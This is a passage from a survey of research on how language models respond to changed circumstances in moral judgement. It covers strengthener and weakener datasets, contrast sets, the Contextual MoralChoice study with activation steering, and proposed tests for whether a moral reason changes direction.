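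The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's judgements with ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, whose account of common morality COMETH also used. It paraphrases a description, divides it into parts and collects a judgement on each paraphrase and part. It then selects the overall verdict that best fits those judgements. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the parts include "shooting a bear", judged negative, and "save your child", judged positive. The final verdict is neutral.

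Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demonstration and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid also lets people see which judgements led to a verdict. However, like Guarini's isolation test, its judgements on separate parts can't show whether a part counts differently in combination with the others.

### Strengtheners and weakeners

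A researcher can ask how a new fact affects a verdict on an act, instead of asking for the verdict itself. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) built a dataset for this purpose in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, and it covers far more everyday norms than MoralExceptQA. The dataset draws on the older idea of defeasible inference, a reasonable conclusion that new evidence can undermine. For example, we infer that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin.

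In their terms, an update is a new sentence about the situation. It is a strengthener if it would make people more confident in a statement and a weakener if it would make them less confident. One part of the dataset applies this to social norms, as in the following item.

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Norm | You should help your family with funeral expenses. |
| Strengthener | They have asked you to chip in. |
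| Weakener | You are not financially stable to help out. |

Rudinger and colleagues took about 10,000 norms from Social Chemistry and showed each norm to five crowdworkers. The workers wrote a strengthener by completing "especially if…" and a weakener by completing "unless…". Three other workers then rated each strengthener and weakener on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". Their ratings matched the writer's intent for 90% of the strengtheners and 85% of the weakeners.

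The resulting task is to decide whether an update strengthens or weakens a norm. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, was right 86.2% of the time after training on the dataset, compared with 87.6% for people. But when Rudinger and colleagues showed the model only the update, it was still right 71.6% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51.6%.

A model given only the update must give the same answer whatever the norm is, so it can't represent any change of direction. Its high score suggests that many updates have a typical direction, or that people use different words when writing strengtheners and weakeners. Rudinger and colleagues describe the second as a known problem with asking people to write examples.

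The model's 14.6-point gain from seeing the norm is not evidence of reversals either. "You are trying to save the life of a child" weakens "it is wrong to kill an animal" but would strengthen "it is okay to kill an animal". The label changes because the two norms give opposite verdicts, even though saving the child counts in favour of killing the animal both times. To look for reversals in this dataset, a researcher would first have to convert every label into whether the context counts for or against the act.

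Writing updates was harder for the models than classifying them. GPT-2 XL, the best model, produced an update with the intended effect on a norm 68% of the time, compared with 87% for people. One model wrote that saving a child's life makes it especially wrong to kill an animal. Models also often produced the same sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener of the same norm. BART's top five strengtheners and top five weakeners shared a sentence for 98% of the norms, and GPT-2's did for 34%.

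Rudinger and colleagues rightly treat such overlaps as errors, because the norm and the rest of the situation were the same both times. The overlaps don't show an understanding that a fact can count either way.

The published version of the data, *Defeasible-NLI*, also includes items for which a worker said that writing a strengthener or weakener was impossible, according to its documentation. The original experiments left these items out. A norm that nobody could weaken might express a reason that always counts the same way, although a worker might also have run out of ideas.

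### One weakener, three explanations

In the funeral example, the weakener makes it less clear that the person should help. The people who need help are the person's family, and the question is whether this fact counts for or against helping. There are at least three accounts of how the lack of money affects that consideration.

On the first account, the family tie still counts in favour of helping, but the need to pay one's own bills outweighs it. The person might feel some regret about not contributing. On the second, being unable to afford the expense disables the reason, so the family tie does not count in favour of contributing money at all. On the third, the family tie now counts against contributing. This is the least natural account, but one could defend it on the grounds that if the person runs out of money, their family will have to support them.

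The dataset can't distinguish these accounts because both of its updates concern a family. A researcher would need to add a pair of sentences about people who are not family:

- You should help your neighbours with funeral expenses. You can easily afford it.
- You should help your neighbours with funeral expenses. You are not financially stable to help out.

She would also write versions of the same two sentences about family and ask people how strongly the person ought or ought not to help in each case. If people say that someone who can afford it has more reason to help family than neighbours, the family tie counts in favour of helping in that context. The same comparison for someone who can't afford it would then distinguish between the three accounts.

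| What the lack of money does to the family tie | Prediction for someone who can't afford it |
|---|---|
| Outweighs it | helping family is better than helping neighbours |
| Disables it | helping family is no better or worse than helping neighbours |
| Reverses it | helping family is worse than helping neighbours |

The five-point ratings that Rudinger and colleagues collected would not be enough for this comparison, because they measure how far an update moves a norm from its starting point, and the norms about family and neighbours start from different points. The scale must also extend from "ought to help" to "ought not to help". If it stopped at "no reason to help", people might give both cases the lowest rating, which would make a reversal look like disabling.

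Even then, a worse rating for helping family would show only a net change of direction. The family tie might still favour helping while making the risk of debt a stronger reason not to, since the debt would fall on relatives. The researcher would also need several versions of each sentence, because a model's answer can change with the wording. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) tests, on the same task, whether models' answers stay consistent when the wording changes.

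### Finding the missing context

A short description often leaves out the fact that would settle the judgement. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) presents a system that asks the user a question before Delphi gives its verdict. The system is trained with rewards based on defeasibility, which favour questions whose answers could change the judgement. The system's first two questions can generally bring out the most important missing facts. The paper also released a dataset of more than 30,000 clarification questions about social and moral situations.

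If someone enters "ignoring a phone call", for example, "Who was calling?" and "When was the call?" would be equally good questions, and together they would produce the four phone-call cases. If those cases are equally likely, knowing only the caller or only the time leaves the verdict at fifty-fifty. A system that chooses each question separately, with a reward based on one answer at a time, could therefore fail to ask about the facts that interact most strongly.

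*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), by Rao and colleagues, asks a model to supply the context itself by describing circumstances that would make an act more or less acceptable and explaining why. For example, setting a fire might be fine at a campsite because the fire is contained and keeps people warm. The dataset contains more than 1.2 million contexts and explanations for 116,000 acts. A language model wrote these in several rounds, learning in each round from a selection of its earlier output.

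Of everything in these datasets, the explanations come closest to recording reasons instead of verdicts. "The fire is contained" suggests that the usual objection no longer applies, while "the signal fire will bring rescuers" suggests that something outweighs it. But because a model generated the explanations, they are evidence of how a model tends to explain a verdict. They may not match what led people to the verdict, or what affected the model's own judgement.

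### Contrast sets for moral stories

A contrast set tests a model on slightly edited versions of existing examples. Most of the edits are meant to change the correct label, so they show whether the model responds to the detail that matters. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) made contrast sets for Moral Stories, one of the sources of the Norm Bank. Each story in Moral Stories has a norm, a situation, the character's intention, and a moral and an immoral action with their consequences.

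Fitzgerald edited the first 333 stories in four ways and tested a classifier based on RoBERTa. Some edits changed the facts so that the correct label changed too. For example, he replaced the cigarettes a child gives her classmates with candy cigarettes. Other edits kept the correct label but added loaded wording, such as "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". He also replaced the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one, and changed characters' names and genders.

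| Test set | Should the label change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | no edit | 99.6% |
| Different names or genders | no | 100% |
| Different norm | no | 98.2% |
| Wording that states a moral verdict | no | 77.1% |
| Wording that implies a moral verdict | no | 59.4% |
| Different facts | yes | 51.6% |

The score of 51.6% means that the classifier changed its answer only about half the time when it should have, not that it was guessing. It was right about nearly all the original stories, so it would have scored close to 0% if it had ignored the new facts. On the sets with loaded wording, where a classifier that ignored the edits would have scored nearly 100%, this one was too sensitive to praise and blame.

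Accuracy also varied with the kind of fact Fitzgerald changed. It was 71.4% for settings and only 26.1% for objects, as with the candy cigarettes. He suggests that the classifier learned to rely more on settings because the stories usually describe them separately at the beginning. But he edited only 23 objects, so the true accuracy for objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 46%. He also wrote the edits and chose the new labels himself, and other people might disagree with some of them.

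These contrast sets are good evidence that a model can score almost perfectly on ordinary test items with a poor grasp of which facts matter. They are weaker evidence about how reasons change. Replacing cigarettes with candy removes the reason against encouraging children to smoke, rather than outweighing, disabling or reversing it, because nobody in the new story is encouraging them to smoke.

A contrast set could test for reversals by making the same edit in two different stories. Fitzgerald changed "gaining weight" to "losing weight" in one story, and the classifier missed the significance of the change. Telling a friend that she seems to be losing weight might be kind if she has been trying to lose weight and hurtful if she is recovering from an eating disorder. Telling her that she seems to be gaining weight might have the opposite effects. The contrast set would pair each remark with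 each friend, making four cases.

### Where current models stand

Most of these scores come from models much older than those people use in 2026, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and RoBERTa, so they should not be taken as limits on what a language model can do. Current leading models do not seem to have published scores on the moral part of Rudinger and colleagues' dataset, on Rao and colleagues' task or on Fitzgerald's contrast sets.

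The nearest recent work concerns defeasible reasoning in general. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) reports that language models have largely saturated SNLI, an older inference benchmark that Rudinger and colleagues extended. *DERELAB* (2026) tests nine models, including GPT-5.1, on automatically generated problems in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Neither shows whether a current model can identify if a moral reason counts for or against an action.

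We would not learn much from a higher score on strengtheners and weakeners either, because RoBERTa was already within 1.4 points of human performance in 2020 and could get most of the labels right without seeing the norm. Running current models on the phone-call and funeral sentences, in several wordings, would test more directly whether they can represent a change of direction, and it would take little effort.

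## Contextual MoralChoice: 22 language models under changed circumstances

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed the circumstances of moral dilemmas, whereas the four-case test in Delphi's answers about phone calls arose by chance. They measured how much the choices of 22 language models changed in response. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, records how often a model chooses each action rather than a single label, so it can show changes too small to reverse a verdict.

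### How the circumstances change

The base dilemmas come from MoralChoice, which Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each sets a moral rule from Gert's list, such as "do not kill", against some benefit of breaking it. Sauter and Schirmer kept the dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the rule. They used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each and checked the results by hand. This left 302 base dilemmas, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations, including one of each kind for the hostage dilemma.

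| Version | Situation |
|---|---|
| Base | A gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and only killing its leader will save them |
| Consequentialist | The same, but killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | The same, with terrified screams and pleas for help on a recording |
| Relational | The same, but the hostages are "your family" |

The options are always to kill the leader or refuse. Saving the hostages already counts in favour of killing in the base version, so the emotional and relational variations look like amplifiers. On Tucker's account, the family tie would work like the marriage in his example.

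Sauter and Schirmer wanted the variations to leave the main outcomes unchanged, but the consequentialist version of this dilemma adds a benefit, preventing further crimes, that the base version doesn't mention. A model that becomes more willing to kill the leader may just be responding to this new reason.

### Preference shifts and flips

Each model answered every version of a dilemma 60 times. Sauter and Schirmer used three ways of asking the question, put the two actions in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times. The share of answers that choose the rule-breaking action is the model's probability p of breaking the rule. The contextual preference shift is then

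shift = p(variation) − p(base)

A positive shift means the new circumstance made the model more likely to break the rule. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the model's preferred action changes, which happens when p crosses 0.5.

One dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the variation spelled out the consequences, people's answers shifted moderately, but some models shifted by 1.0, the largest possible amount. Since p is always between 0 and 1, those models must have flipped from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it.

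Smaller shifts and flips need not go together, as these invented numbers show.

| Rule-breaking answers in the base version | Rule-breaking answers in the variation | Shift | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 0.20 | no |
| 27 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 0.10 | yes |

A high flip rate may therefore mean only that a model was close to evenly divided on many dilemmas. To check this, Sauter and Schirmer counted the base dilemmas in which p was between 0.4 and 0.6. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such dilemmas but still flipped often, so near-even splits do not explain their flips.

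The shift measured in a single dilemma is noisy. For a model near 50%, the difference between two sets of 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.09, so a shift of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Averages over more than a hundred dilemmas are much more reliable.

### Which models moved, and how far

Sauter and Schirmer downloaded or queried the models in November 2025.

| Developer | Models |
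|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Mistral, and others building on its models | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr 7B |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 |

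In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break it, and most of the average shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. Across the models, consequentialist variations had the largest effect, followed by emotional and then relational ones. Some models differed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded most to emotional and relational changes.

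With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 moved relatively little, with shifts of 0.053 for consequentialist, 0.037 for emotional and 0.047 for relational variations. Qwen3 8B's shifts were 0.175, 0.068 and 0.061 respectively. Switching reasoning on changed GPT-5.1's shifts by at most 0.014 but reduced Qwen3 8B's consequentialist shift to 0.116.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more, so these figures are a poor predictor of how later models will respond.

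Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that the size of a model's shift does not depend on how strictly it follows the rules in the base dilemmas. They plotted each model's average p in the variations against its average p in the base dilemmas and fitted a straight line. If every model moved by the same amount, the line would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 1.07 for consequentialist, 0.87 for emotional and 0.89 for relational variations, and none of them differed significantly from 1.

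With only 22 models, however, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the emotional slope runs from 0.72 to 1.02. The fitted line predicts an emotional shift of about 0.08 for a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time at baseline, and about 0.055 for one that breaks it 50% of the time. The data show that context can affect strict models too, but they are consistent with either a constant shift or one moderately related to baseline strictness.

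### How people moved

For comparison, 132 volunteers judged 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. They were told to follow their first intuition.

| Variation | People's average shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relational | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

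People's judgments shifted most when the beneficiary was someone close to them, whereas most models' judgments shifted most when the text spelled out good consequences. This suggests a difference between people and models, but the three intervals overlap so much that the true order of the effects in people could be different. Sauter and Schirmer point out that asking for quick answers may also have favoured emotional and relational considerations over calculation.

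They then asked whether models that agree with people about the base dilemmas also shift on the same dilemmas as people do. To measure agreement, they classified each set of answers as for breaking the rule, against it, or ambiguous. GPT-4o mini did best, matching people on 13 of 20 dilemmas. To compare the shifts, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high if the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most. OpenHermes 2.5 matched people on only 7 base dilemmas, but its correlations were 0.52 for consequentialist variations and 0.61 for emotional ones.

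Sauter and Schirmer conclude from such cases that the two kinds of agreement are largely separate, but their full results suggest a closer connection. Across the 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations correlates with its baseline agreement at about 0.6. OpenHermes 2.5 is an exception to this fairly clear tendency. Baseline agreement is some evidence that a model responds to context as people do, though it doesn't guarantee it.

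The correlations for individual models are mostly weak. Of the 66, 48 are positive, but only six are statistically significant on their own. Noise in the human data may be part of the reason. With 33 people per version, the shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of about 0.12, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model that perfectly tracked people's true shifts would correlate imperfectly with these measurements.

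### Changing a model's sensitivity from the inside

Sauter and Schirmer also looked for context sensitivity inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations.

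To build the vector for a type of variation, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt for each base dilemma and its variation, and subtracted the first from the second. They then took a weighted average of the differences over 106 dilemmas. Each dilemma's weight was the increase in p that the variation caused, or zero if p fell. If h is the original list of activations and s is the steering vector, the new activations are

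h + αs

rescaled to the same overall length as h. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive value should make the model more sensitive to the circumstance, and a negative value less sensitive.

The method worked on 32 dilemmas that were not used to build the vectors. The table is calculated from the straight lines Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results.

| Variation | Shift at α = −5 | Shift at α = 0 | Shift at α = 5 |
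|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Emotional | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Relational | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Strong steering lowered the model's scores by one to three percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. Plain-language instructions also changed its sensitivity, but the steering vector had a larger effect in most comparisons and allowed finer control.

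The experiment shows that these vectors affect the model's choices, but it is less clear that they represent reasons. A vector that represented "these people are my family" and one that represented "break the rule" would both raise p in these dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer also added the vectors to base dilemmas, where nobody mentions a family tie, and the model again became more willing to break the rule, a result that either kind of vector would produce.

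A researcher could tell them apart by steering the model in a dilemma where the family tie counts in favour of keeping the rule. Suppose the agent has promised to look after a sick relative and could break that promise by going to a concert. A "family" vector should make the model more likely to keep the promise, while a "break the rule" vector should make it less likely.

The weighting also makes the method unsuitable for finding reversals. If a circumstance made the model less willing to break the rule in some dilemma, that dilemma got zero weight in the vector. Sauter and Schirmer had a good practical reason for the weighting, since weighted vectors controlled behaviour better than unweighted ones. But someone looking for a reason that changes direction would want to build a separate vector from the excluded dilemmas and compare the two.

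Even a single vector would not rule out a reversal, because the same internal change can have opposite effects on the output, as with Guarini's hidden layer.

### Does the same change ever push the other way?

Contextual MoralChoice provides only half of a four-case test for each dilemma, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not study how several moral factors interact.

But the same kind of change appears in many dilemmas. We would have reason to suspect a reversal if a family tie raised p in some of the 178 relational variations and clearly lowered it in others. The shifts show little sign of this. Some models had small negative shifts in some dilemmas, but nearly all the large shifts were positive.

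Chance could produce many of the small negative shifts. If the true shift were 0.05 in every dilemma and the model chose each action about half the time, about three in ten measured shifts would be negative. A researcher could rerun the dilemmas with the most negative shifts, collecting more answers for each, to see whether any stay negative.

The results are similar when the dilemmas are grouped by moral rule. Twenty-four combinations of a rule and a type of variation have at least five dilemmas. The average shift across models was positive in all 24 and significantly above zero in 21. Among the smaller combinations, the only negative average was −0.013, for relational changes to a single dilemma about cheating.

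The size of the effect varies with context. Spelling out consequences raised p by an average of 0.139 in dilemmas about disabling someone but by 0.004 in those about cheating. In dilemmas that include an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three types of variation shifted people's judgments a lot and the models' hardly at all. For the models, an order seems to weaken or disable the new consideration, but it does not reverse its direction.

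Sauter and Schirmer built this consistency into the dataset by writing only variations that they expected to favour breaking the rule. The consequentialist variations mention only the benefits of breaking it, the emotional ones describe only the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and the relational ones make the beneficiary a friend or relative. Sauter and Schirmer note that vivid emotional language can have the opposite effect on people when it describes the harm an action directly causes.

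That opposite effect would not show that any reason had reversed. Vivid language could strengthen the reason to save the hostages in one version and the reason not to kill the leader in another. Emotional language would then shift choices in opposite directions, even though each underlying reason kept its direction.

### Four versions of the hostage dilemma

A family tie in an official role is a better candidate for reversal. Private citizens usually have more reason to help relatives than strangers, but an official who makes an exception for relatives may be abusing the position. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people shifted little when the added kinship did not override a professional duty, which hints that such roles matter. Models often shifted more than people in these settled cases.

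The hostage dilemma could test this if a researcher varied the agent's role as well as the hostages' identity.

| | The hostages are strangers | The hostages are your family |
|---|---|---|
| You are a private citizen who has found the gang's leader | a | b |
| You are the officer in charge and must treat all hostages alike | c | d |

Each letter is the probability of choosing to kill the leader. The effect of the family tie is b − a for the citizen and d − c for the officer. If the first is positive and the second is negative, the net effect has reversed.

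Sixty answers per version would be too few to detect a modest reversal. With 400, the standard error of each difference would be at most about 0.035 if the answers were independent, so an effect of −0.10 would be detectable. Collecting 20 answers to each of 20 wordings would be better than collecting 400 answers to one.

An atomist could still explain a negative effect for the officer. The family tie might favour rescue as strongly as it does in other cases, but be outweighed by a separate reason against using public power for private ends. The researcher could test this by adding that the officer has told her superiors about the tie and they have asked her to stay in charge. If the negative effect then disappeared, the model was probably responding to the conflict of interest rather than to the tie itself.

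*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this design. Its researchers asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime, and varied the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness is to the perpetrator. They used four levels of seriousness and four of closeness, from stranger to family member, with 27 prompts for each combination. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

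Because the experiment crosses closeness with seriousness, it can measure how closeness affects reporting at every level of seriousness. Overall, in all six models, reporting became less common as closeness increased and more common as the crime became more serious. This suggests that seriousness outweighs loyalty and may weaken it, but does not turn loyalty into a reason to report. Such a reversal was conceivable, since someone might shield a brother who shoved a stranger but feel a special responsibility to report him for a savage beating.

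Closeness made little difference when the researchers asked whether it was right to report the crime, and every model's median rate of "yes" answers was above 90%. Closeness mattered much more when they asked whether people do report it. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people do not do so. When the researchers asked what the model itself would do, the answers resembled those about what is right.

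A model can therefore use a consideration to predict what people do and give it almost no weight in its own verdict. A researcher who tests for a reversal should keep the question fixed across all four cases and avoid questions that nearly always get the same answer. If 99% of a model's answers about reporting are "yes" at one level of closeness, an increase at another level would be almost impossible to detect.

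### Sensitivity or inconsistency?

A model's answers can also change for no good reason. Sauter and Schirmer cite Oh and Demberg (2025), who found that trivial changes of format affect models' moral judgements, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), who found that these judgements also vary with the way the models are prompted. Averaging over three forms of the question and both orders of the actions guards against some of this, but not against quirks in the wording of the dilemma itself, because each version has only one text.

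Random differences in wording would raise p in some dilemmas and lower it in others, so they can't easily explain why the average shifts are positive in nearly every model. A systematic effect could explain this. For example, models might become more likely to choose any action the text appears to justify, or they might respond to the extra length. The consequentialist and emotional variations are 10 to 12 words longer than the base dilemmas on average. The relational variations are less than two words longer but still shifted most models, so length can't be the whole explanation. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant changes.

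In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried to measure inconsistency directly. They asked three small open models about four scenarios, using prompts that each suggested an ethical outlook. For each scenario and outlook, they wrote three prompts, translated each model's three answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions.

The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, represents 7 of 9 pairs, all about lying to a mother with dementia and all from prompts that emphasized duties. Across the four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under duty-based prompts and 7 of 36 under utilitarian ones.

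Some of these conflicting answers may be reasonable responses to different questions. One prompt about the mother stresses that lying to her violates a duty to tell the truth, while another stresses that telling her the truth neglects a duty to protect her. Both then ask, "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second.

A utilitarian example about library funding makes the problem clearer. In one prompt, giving money to small branches helps people who have no other internet access, and this benefit outweighs the convenience of city users. In another, spreading the money evenly overwhelms the busy branches and reduces total library use. Llama 3.1 8B treated an even distribution as obligatory in the first case but allowed that favouring the busy branches might be justified in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a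 contradiction, but a consistent utilitarian should change her answer when the facts about total benefit change.

The opposite mistake is to treat every change as moral insight. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026), a preprint without peer review, describes the disagreement as one between universalism and particularism. If a manager is less willing to lay off 50 employees after learning one of their names, a universalist may see bias, while a particularist may see proper attention to a person. Data on how often people respond this way can't settle which view is right.

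The preprint separately measures how much the models' answers vary when only irrelevant details change, such as when "50 employees" becomes "fifty staff members" or the sentences are reordered. Particularists and their opponents can agree that such details should not affect a verdict in ordinary cases, so this variation is a useful baseline for judging the effect of a more contested change.

Its own figures are too unreliable to use, since the abstract gives the share of variation due to arbitrary causes as 32–34% and the results section gives it as 62–63%. The calculation for individual participants is also a problem because it assumes that each feature has a fixed effect and counts any variation this doesn't explain as arbitrary, so a reversal would look like noise. In the worked example with four equally common cases, the additive model explains 80% of the variation in the scores. The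 remaining 20% is entirely due to the reversal, but this method would count it as arbitrary.

A researcher could compare each variation with a mirrored version and an irrelevant change. In the hostage dilemma, the usual variation adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes. The mirrored version would add that it could provoke further crimes, and the irrelevant version would add a sentence of similar length about the weather. The table gives invented shifts for three models.

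| What the model responds to | Benefit of killing added | Cost of killing added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the new fact | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Any extra text | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Both | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

All three models would get the same score in Contextual MoralChoice, which measures only the first column. Subtracting the effect of the irrelevant sentence from the last model's shifts leaves +0.06 and −0.06, so that model responds to the new fact as well as to the extra text.

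Passing this test would show that a model responds to what a circumstance means. To look for a reversal, the researcher would still need the four versions with the citizen and the officer, and she should add an irrelevant sentence to each as a control. She should also repeat the test with new wordings and new dilemmas about officials and their relatives. If the family tie keeps counting against the act whenever an official must be impartial, the reversal is a regular part of how the model judges. If the tie counts for the act in one paraphrase and against it in the next, the model is probably inconsistent.

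## Do models identify the consideration that matters?

A model could pass the four-case test in every wording without responding to the reason that makes its verdicts right. In the hostage dilemma, for example, a model that becomes less willing to rescue the officer's relatives may have recognized that officials must be impartial. Or it may be predicting a bad ending because it has learned that stories about officers who favour their families usually have one.

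Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, draw this distinction between moral performance and moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

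### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, not because he is honest. A customer could expose his motive by finding a situation in which cheating is more profitable.

A system that makes no mistakes is a harder case. A lookup table like the one in Guarini's objection to extreme holism could hold a wise judge's verdict on every combination of 20 features. It would get every case right, including every reversal. But looking up the verdict on an enjoyable beating would use no other entry in the table and nothing about enjoyment or harm. If this table doesn't respond to reasons, then correct verdicts on every case are not enough to show that a model does.

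One can reply that responding to a reason is just a stable pattern of correct shifts. We also judge people by what they do and would do as circumstances change. The shopkeeper fails this test because he would change his prices if cheating became profitable, and the table fails it because it has no entry for a case with a twenty-first feature. A table for 300 features would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any real system that handles such variety must use something the cases have in common.

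This resolves the example of the table, but it doesn't show what a real system uses. A model that recognizes cruelty and a model that predicts public disapproval will agree wherever the public disapproves of cruelty. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a case of cruelty that most people would applaud. Each rival explanation suggests a similar test, and if a pattern of verdicts holds across many of these tests, few rival explanations remain. Verdicts still can't settle everything, since the scores in the worked example fit several accounts of the reasons behind them. If researchers could trust a model's own explanation, it would help them choose between these accounts.

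### Three difficulties for any test

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three problems that Haas and colleagues identify in testing moral competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. The worry, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions they are unlikely to have seen before.

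The second problem, moral multidimensionality, is closest to the dispute about holism. Many considerations interact in a moral case, and a competent judge must also ignore the irrelevant ones. In UAB Reporter's example, people usually object to lying to one's spouse but accept it as part of planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The surprise party changes the verdict without clearly reversing a reason. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary many details, both relevant and irrelevant.

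The third is pluralism. Moral views differ across cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible outlooks, so a reason could appear to reverse when only the outlook has changed. If the word "picnic" prompts a model to answer like a hedonist and "beating" prompts it to answer like a strict moralist, enjoyment will appear to change direction even though it always counts the same way within each outlook.

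Models' sensitivity to format complicates any such test. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they were multiple choice or called for a brief open response. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers.

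### Finding the relevant facts

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested more than moral verdicts. They gave people and models short stories and asked them to list the morally relevant features, say how important each one was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and identify any further information they would need.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. The researchers collected answers from six models and from 22 people without philosophical training, each of whom responded to three stories. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converted these choices into a score β for each source of answers, so that

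P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The human answers have a score of 0. A model with a score of 0.33 would therefore beat them about 58% of the time.

No model did significantly worse than people on any task. Four did better at identifying relevant features, three at weighing them and four at noticing missing information. Only GPT-4o did better at explaining why the features mattered.

The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. The researchers also recruited professional philosophers. The table shows how often each model's list of relevant features would beat the list from people without training, calculated from the scores that differed significantly from zero.

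| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. No model differed clearly from people at explaining why features mattered or reaching a conclusion, but Gemini did better at noticing missing information. The philosophers did no better than the other human participants on any task.

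Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models because their tidy stories have already been stripped of details that don't matter. The results support this, but the second experiment changed several things at once. Its stories were new as well as cluttered, so models may have lost the benefit of having seen them in training. The human standard was also high because the researchers chose the best of several answers to each story, so "worse than people" means worse than a good human answer. Even Claude's answers would win about two in five of these comparisons. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

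The third task comes closest to testing valence, but the assessors only decided which answer explained the features better. They didn't record whether each feature counted for or against the act, so a fluent answer could win even if it got one direction wrong.

### Ignoring what does not matter

Newer models seem to handle clutter better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 wrote the 1,000 test cases, which cover combinations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five kinds of moral concern taken from a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory.

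The researchers asked each model to list the relevant features of every case, then asked again after adding an emotional or neutral story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat. Some of the added details would matter morally in other circumstances, so they are a useful test for holism. A model must recognize that a fact which is often a reason is not one in this case.

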